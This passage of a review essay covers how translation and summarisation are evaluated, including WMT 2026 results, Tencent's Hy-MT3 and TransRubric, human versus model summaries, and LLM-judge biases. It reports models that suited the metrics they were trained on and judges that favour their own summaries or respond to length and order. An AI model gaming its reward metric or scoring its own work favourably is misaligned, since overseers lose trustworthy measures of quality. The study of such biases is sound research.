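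Two obvious fixes did not work well. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others still left 87 flagged documents, because when several candidates are in Russian, they resemble one another. Having GPT-5.5 correct the chosen translations removed all but one of the genuine errors, but it rewrote more than 98% of the documents when fewer than 5% had the problem.

The remedy that worked was a penalty on each candidate's score:

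new score = z − 3 × p

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's metric score exceeds the average for that document, and p is the program's confidence that the language is wrong. A Russian candidate with a z of 1.5 and a p of 0.9 drops to −1.2, below a Kazakh one at 1.4. The penalty reduced the number of flagged documents to zero. It worsened MetricX scores very little, since the wrong-language versions had usually won by a small margin.

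The same penalty could go into a reward for reinforcement learning, but it works only as well as the language identifier. The penalty also lowered the scores of correct Indonesian translations, and it would help with Egyptian Arabic only if the identifier could tell Egyptian from Standard Arabic.

Counting predicted errors is a risky alternative. On translations from 2025, xCOMET marked 6.8 errors per paragraph, while a human rater marked 0.7. The selection methods with the fewest marked errors achieved this partly by keeping fluent text in the wrong language.

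Shy-hunyuan-MT's training included two common safeguards, a KL penalty and a reward that mixes several scores. Neither helps much when all the scores miss the same problems. Some teams now use comparisons instead of single scores. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes LLM judges that choose between two candidate translations. The judges are instructed to ignore the candidates' order and length, which addresses biases that the developers already know about.

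### The 2026 competition

WMT changed its rules after 2025, planning to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones and not to publish an automatic ranking beforehand. It also recommended the 2025 Hunyuan model as a starting point for new entries. The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists no paper on a Hunyuan system for the general translation task. Without a new Hunyuan entry or a preliminary automatic ranking, there was no direct repeat of the 2025 comparison.

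Kanojia and colleagues also entered their selected translations in the competition, where people evaluated them. Their final selection method relied mainly on MetricX, together with the language penalty. The translations it chose from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 2 points of the strongest systems on the same texts. When it chose a translation by an open model specialised in translation, the score was 14 to 17 points behind those systems, and 24 points behind on transcripts of speech.

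Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both groups (82.8 and 82.5), so harder texts don't explain the difference. Both of the stronger models had translated these documents too, so in many cases selecting with MetricX had probably discarded a better translation. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems on the same kinds of metrics. A gap between metric scores and human judgement therefore recurred in 2026 for a system that used a metric to select its output, but the evidence for a system trained on metrics still comes from 2025.

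References can favour a system that wrote some of them. In part of the 2026 human ranking, GPT-5.5 came eighth, but it had the highest chrF score of any system when Kanojia and colleagues used their selected translations as references. It had written 23% of those references. Otherwise the references worked well. On texts that also had a human translation from scratch, chrF ranked 30 systems much as people did, whichever kind of reference it used (Kendall correlations of 0.83 and 0.82).

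*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the systems with an LLM judge before the human scores were available. Machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper notes that its judge may simply rank polished text higher, and that only human ratings could confirm whether this is so.

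### Hy-MT3 and its rubric

Tencent's newest translation models, released in November 2026, cover 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version. *Hy-MT3* reports their quality mainly through TransRubric, described at the beginning, which uses an LLM judge with a list of criteria. Each score is the average of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. On 5,000 texts from real use, the largest model scored 91.3 and its predecessor 83.6. According to the same judges, the share of translations with a mistranslation fell from 56.0% to 31.8%, and the share with omissions or additions fell from 21.2% to 5.5%.

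In the comparison with ten professional raters, TransRubric matched the experts' verdict on 59.9% of 651 pairs. Three people did better, with 60.1% to 61.3%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the top four are practically level. The way the experts reached their verdict may favour the human raters. TransRubric has an advantage too, because it averages two models, and an average is steadier than a single score, as it would be with two people.

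This comparison covered only Chinese and English. Tencent also tested TransRubric on the WMT 2026 ratings, which include other languages, but with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. That version scored 0.744 on single translations and 0.920 on systems, almost the same as the official entry built on the same model. These results are largely due to Gemini, and they don't show that DeepSeek and Qwen are reliable judges in 102 languages.

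The judges may also favour their own translations. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest TransRubric average, 2 points ahead of the next model. When GPT-OSS-120B did the scoring instead, DeepSeek came fourth.

Hy-MT3 also scored higher than its predecessor with the second judge, but often by a smaller margin. On the WMT 2026 texts, the largest model gained 12.6 points with TransRubric and 5.7 with GPT-OSS-120B. On a set of difficult Chinese and English texts, the gains were 7.6 and 1.0. Part of the difference arises because TransRubric tends to spread models' scores further apart. Tencent writes that it wanted an evaluation method that would also guide development, so later versions could come to suit TransRubric as Shy-hunyuan-MT suited its metrics.

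The human ratings of Hy-MT3 cover only text from video games, on which it scored 89.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.7. Tencent designed that evaluation with the team behind its own game Honor of Kings.

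## Summaries by current models against summaries written by people

OpenAI's raters compared its models' summaries with references that Reddit users and newspapers had written for other purposes. By 2023, models also seemed to match writers who were paid to summarise, and Pu, Gao and Wan titled a paper *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. But Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, and their raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

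### Five kinds of text

The human summaries came from five existing datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Human summary | Texts rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Synopses by editors | 300 |
| SciNews | Scientific papers | News articles for general readers | 300 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | One combined summary, author not stated | 200 |
| VISTA | Recorded conference talks | Abstract of the paper | 300 |
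| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | Official summaries | 720 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised the same material. Each model received detailed instructions for the type of text and could write at most 1,024 tokens.

The raters were crowdworkers who had passed a test. They scored summaries of 20 texts that an expert with a doctorate in the field had already scored, and their scores on every criterion had to correlate with the expert's at 0.65 or higher. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 passed. For each text, three raters saw the source and all six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then ranked the six.

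Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84, far higher than in most of the studies described so far. This is partly because the researchers selected raters who agreed with the experts, sent reminders when agreement fell, and excluded raters whose ratings differed too much from the others'.

### Where the human summaries were better

The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness (whether the key points are there) and faithfulness (whether the claims are accurate). Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence, which covered grammar and organisation. Most differences in conciseness were not significant.

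Liu and colleagues worried that the models might have seen the published summaries in training, so they paid 81 crowdworkers to write 120 new ones without AI tools, following the same instructions as the models. The table shows the human score minus the models' average, first for the published summaries and then for the new ones.

| Criterion | CNNSum | SciNews | DiverseSumm | VISTA | EurLexSum |
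|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.51 |
| Faithfulness | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.44 |
| Coherence | −0.10 / −0.08 | −0.11 / −0.08 | −0.06 / −0.08 | −0.12 / −0.09 | −0.05 / −0.05 |
| Conciseness | −0.06 / −0.03 | −0.09 / −0.05 | 0.07 / 0.08 | −0.05 / −0.03 | −0.10 / −0.07 |

The comparison shows only that the new human summaries scored slightly higher than the old ones. It can't establish the researchers' conclusion that memorised references had masked part of the human advantage, because the models summarised the same published texts in both cases and would have benefited equally from anything they remembered.

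The results for the novels are also hard to explain. According to the instructions, a novel could be longer than 100,000 Chinese characters, which takes several hours to read. The crowdworkers had two hours to read a novel and summarise it. The paper does not report how long the raters spent on each novel, but they can hardly have read 300 of them closely. Yet their agreement on informativeness was higher for the novels (0.84) than for any other dataset.

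Four automatic fact-checkers also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They split each summary into single claims and checked these against the source and the web. All four ran on GPT-5.4, so their results are not fully independent.

When the programs could check claims only against the source, human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.69, below the models' average of 0.74. Science journalists often add background that is true but not in the paper. Studies that count every such addition as an error will find that people make more errors than models. On the other four datasets, the human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher than the models' summaries.

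Better prompting closed only a small part of the gap between model and human summaries. On 120 texts, the human summary was more informative than a model's 71% of the time, and 66% of the time when the models first listed the main claims. The human summary was more faithful 68% of the time, and 64% of the time when the models checked and revised their drafts.

### Earlier results on news

The preference test in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared only models, although the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that people prefer model summaries to human ones. The researchers asked 120 people which summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles they would like to see when browsing the web, and deliberately did not define quality. People strongly preferred GPT-3 to two models trained on news summaries, although GPT-3 scored 7 points lower on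 ROUGE-L on average.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) included human summaries. Crowdworkers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The model in the table is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
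| CNN and Daily Mail, references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, GPT-3 | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BBC, references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| BBC, GPT-3 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The BBC references did so badly because nobody had written them as summaries. Each reference is the opening of an article, which the dataset removes from the text, so it often contains facts that are not in the remaining text.

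Zhang and colleagues then hired freelancers to write high-quality summaries of 100 of the articles. This time, raters found the human and GPT-3 summaries about equally good on average, but some consistently preferred the freelancers' summaries and others the model's.

### Why the results differ

Weak references explain much of GPT-3's lead in the news study, because the lead disappeared when summaries by freelance writers replaced them. They don't explain why human writers were level with models in 2023 but clearly ahead in 2026. The writers in the newer study may have been better, but nobody has compared the two groups.

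Progress in the models should have had the opposite effect, since all five models in the 2026 study are far more capable than GPT-3.

Liu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the question raters were asked. They argue that raters who give only an overall preference are swayed by fluent writing, and that separate criteria reveal missing content. However, their own raters also ranked the summaries by overall quality, and still put the human ones first. Zhang and colleagues' raters used separate criteria, and rated the model above the references on all of them. The question may still have had some effect, because Liu and colleagues' raters gave their overall ranking just after scoring informativeness and faithfulness. Testing this would require asking similar raters both questions about the same summaries.

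Source length is a more promising explanation. The news articles in the earlier datasets averaged 430 to 760 words, while the 2026 study used novels, laws and full scientific papers. When Liu and colleagues divided the papers by length, LLM judges rated the human summaries 0.18 points higher for informativeness in the shortest third and 0.54 points higher in the longest. Models may be worse at picking out what matters when the text is long. The 2026 study did not include single news articles, though, so it can't show whether the human lead would disappear on them.

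The length of the summaries is harder to assess. In Goyal and colleagues' test, GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 and 40 for the other models, and the extra length may have helped GPT-3. Liu and colleagues report that the human summaries were shorter than the models', by 3% to 20% of the length of the source. This can't be right for the longest novels, because 3% of 100,000 characters is 3,000 characters, more than a model could write in 1,024 tokens. Length bias did not help the human summaries if they really were shorter on the other datasets. If they weren't, the token limit may have cut some content from the models' summaries, and the instructions to raters do explain how to score truncated summaries.

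The raters also differed, and the two panels in SummEval show how much that can affect the results. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), a small study, also found a human lead, but a narrower one. The specialists compared a human summary with summaries by three older models. They ranked the human one first in 52% of responses, about twice the rate expected by chance, but Claude Sonnet's summaries scored almost as well. The specialists correctly identified the human summary 64% of the time, so some may have favoured it because they recognised it.

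People may like summaries that combine human and model writing best. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose between three kinds of research abstract. They chose human abstracts edited by a language model 45% of the time, and each of the other two kinds, written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, 27% to 28% of the time.

### Models judging their own summaries

Liu and colleagues also had the five models judge the summaries. The models preferred the human-written summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the human raters did. For each text, they ranked the summaries on each criterion much as the raters did, with Kendall correlations of 0.61 to 0.78. When choosing between two summaries, they agreed with the majority of raters 72% to 84% of the time. The paper does not report how often a single rater agreed with the majority, so it is unclear how close this is to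 the best possible result.

These win rates leave out each model's judgement of its own summaries, which can distort the average. On faithfulness, the four judges other than Claude put the human summaries 0.49 points ahead of Claude's. Including Claude's own scores cut the lead to 0.26. Since Claude was only one of five judges, its scores must have been about 1.15 points more favourable to its own summaries than the others' were on average.

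Self-preference had its largest average effect on faithfulness. Across the five models, including their judgements of their own summaries lowered the human score relative to the model's by an average of 0.14 points for faithfulness, 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness. The researchers nevertheless conclude that self-preference shows mainly on coherence and conciseness, where it turned three small human leads into small model leads.

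This matters for another of their tests, in which each model wrote an abstract of the paper. The researchers found eight errors in the five abstracts. Most are clear, such as Claude naming Cohen's kappa where the study had used Krippendorff's alpha. But they also count as an error Gemini's statement that self-preference mainly raises scores for informativeness and faithfulness, although the paper's own figures show that Gemini was right about faithfulness.

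*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), by contrast, found that language models preferred generated summaries to human ones, and that this preference grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. The models also favoured summaries generated by other models, so excluding their judgements of their own summaries would not remove the bias. If the judges in Liu and colleagues' study had the same bias, the human summaries won despite it. The two studies used different texts and models, and nobody has worked out why their judges had opposite preferences.

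### Judges that follow length and order

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, looked for biases without using human ratings. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. The order doesn't affect which summary is better, so a judge that picks a different summary the second time must be wrong at least once.

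At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the time. The researchers then made the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as the article, with a program counting the words. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although winning summaries were only about one word longer than losing ones on average.

With length controlled, the order of the summaries had a large effect. The table shows how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position in both orders.

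| Judge | Article shown first: chose first summary twice | Article shown first: chose second summary twice | Article shown last: chose first summary twice | Article shown last: chose second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

When the article came first, DeepSeek's verdicts were no more consistent than coin tosses, which would contradict each other half the time. In seven of the eight set-ups, the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the summaries for each text, which stops this bias from helping any one system but leaves the individual verdicts unreliable.

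Zarei and colleagues reduced the contradictions by letting judges declare a tie and having them write an analysis of each summary before choosing. When the judges compared the summaries on separate criteria, the two changes together cut order-related disagreement by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from ties. Judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and picked the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. Without human ratings, nobody knows whether people would also have found the tied summaries equally good.

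The judges also often disagreed with each other. On single comparisons, with ties allowed and both orders of the summaries combined, Cohen's kappa between two judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. All four still produced broadly similar rankings of the summarising models, because many of their disagreements cancelled out over 1,200 comparisons. Some of the disagreement came from judges being inconsistent with themselves. When the researchers repeated identical requests, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11% to 15% of their choices between summaries, while the other two judges changed fewer than 5%.

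The study found no self-preference, but only GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries. When the article came first, its summaries won 55.1% of their comparisons with itself as judge and 55.3% with the other judges. This result is compatible with Claude favouring itself, since models may differ and Zarei and colleagues had removed differences in length.

### Marking errors in hotel summaries

Asking people to mark each error in a summary should be more informative than asking for a score, as it is for translations, but only if they mark the same errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested this on short "highlights" that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. In one error, the model wrote that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River.

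The researchers paid 124 crowdworkers to mark anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Two people marked each of 496 highlights. The table shows the overlap between their markings as an F1 score, where 1 is a complete match. The loose score ignores the type of error.

| Who marked the errors | Long descriptions: strict | Long descriptions: loose | Short descriptions: strict | Short descriptions: loose |
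|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 0.08–0.09 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Gemma 3 and a person | 0.04–0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.20–0.23 |

Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. When trivago's experts examined a sample of the errors workers had marked, they found that slightly more than half were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked facts they could not quickly find in the description.

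On long descriptions, no language model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. On short ones, GPT-4o did about as well as a second person, although the paper concludes that no model did. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is good at finding errors, because it marked far more of them than people did, often for nonsensical reasons. The o3-mini model marked very few errors but was usually right about those it marked.

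A simpler task worked better when many people did it. In an earlier dataset of 120 highlights, 19 to 22 people who had passed an attention check gave each highlight one of four labels: no errors, invented information, a contradiction, or both. The share who saw an error had an absolute correlation of 0.63 with a count of how many of the highlight's words also occurred in the description. The same count had almost no correlation with any type of error when two people marked the errors. Two careless markings per text are probably too noisy for testing a metric.

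Most of the errors would also have done little harm. Of 60 markings the researchers assessed for business impact, 32 were not real errors and only two were serious enough to risk a compensation claim or damage to the company's reputation.

### Summarising reviews across languages

Liu and colleagues found that models write smoothly but miss content. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) points to a different weakness in languages other than English. Models summarised Amazon and restaurant reviews written in several languages, usually producing the summary in another language. Raters scored 17 models from 1 to 7 on faithfulness, coverage, coherence and naturalness.

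Across 12 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 6.05, followed by GPT-4.1 with 5.99. Of the 17 models, 15 scored lowest on naturalness. Some summaries contained untranslated quotations, and others were in the wrong dialect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.84 for naturalness and 6.19 for coverage. There were no human summaries for comparison, so a person might have covered more than even a model with a high coverage score. The raters also read many of the reviews in a machine translation by another Gemini model, and may have missed errors that both models made.

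The larger LLM judges agreed with people about which of two models was better for 87% to 91% of pairs. When comparing two individual summaries, the best judges agreed with people only about half the time, though here missing a tie also counted as an error. For several of the models, GPT-4.1 gave almost every summary a perfect score. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges ranked the models correctly by responding to something other than the four criteria, which would make the judges a poor source of rewards for training.
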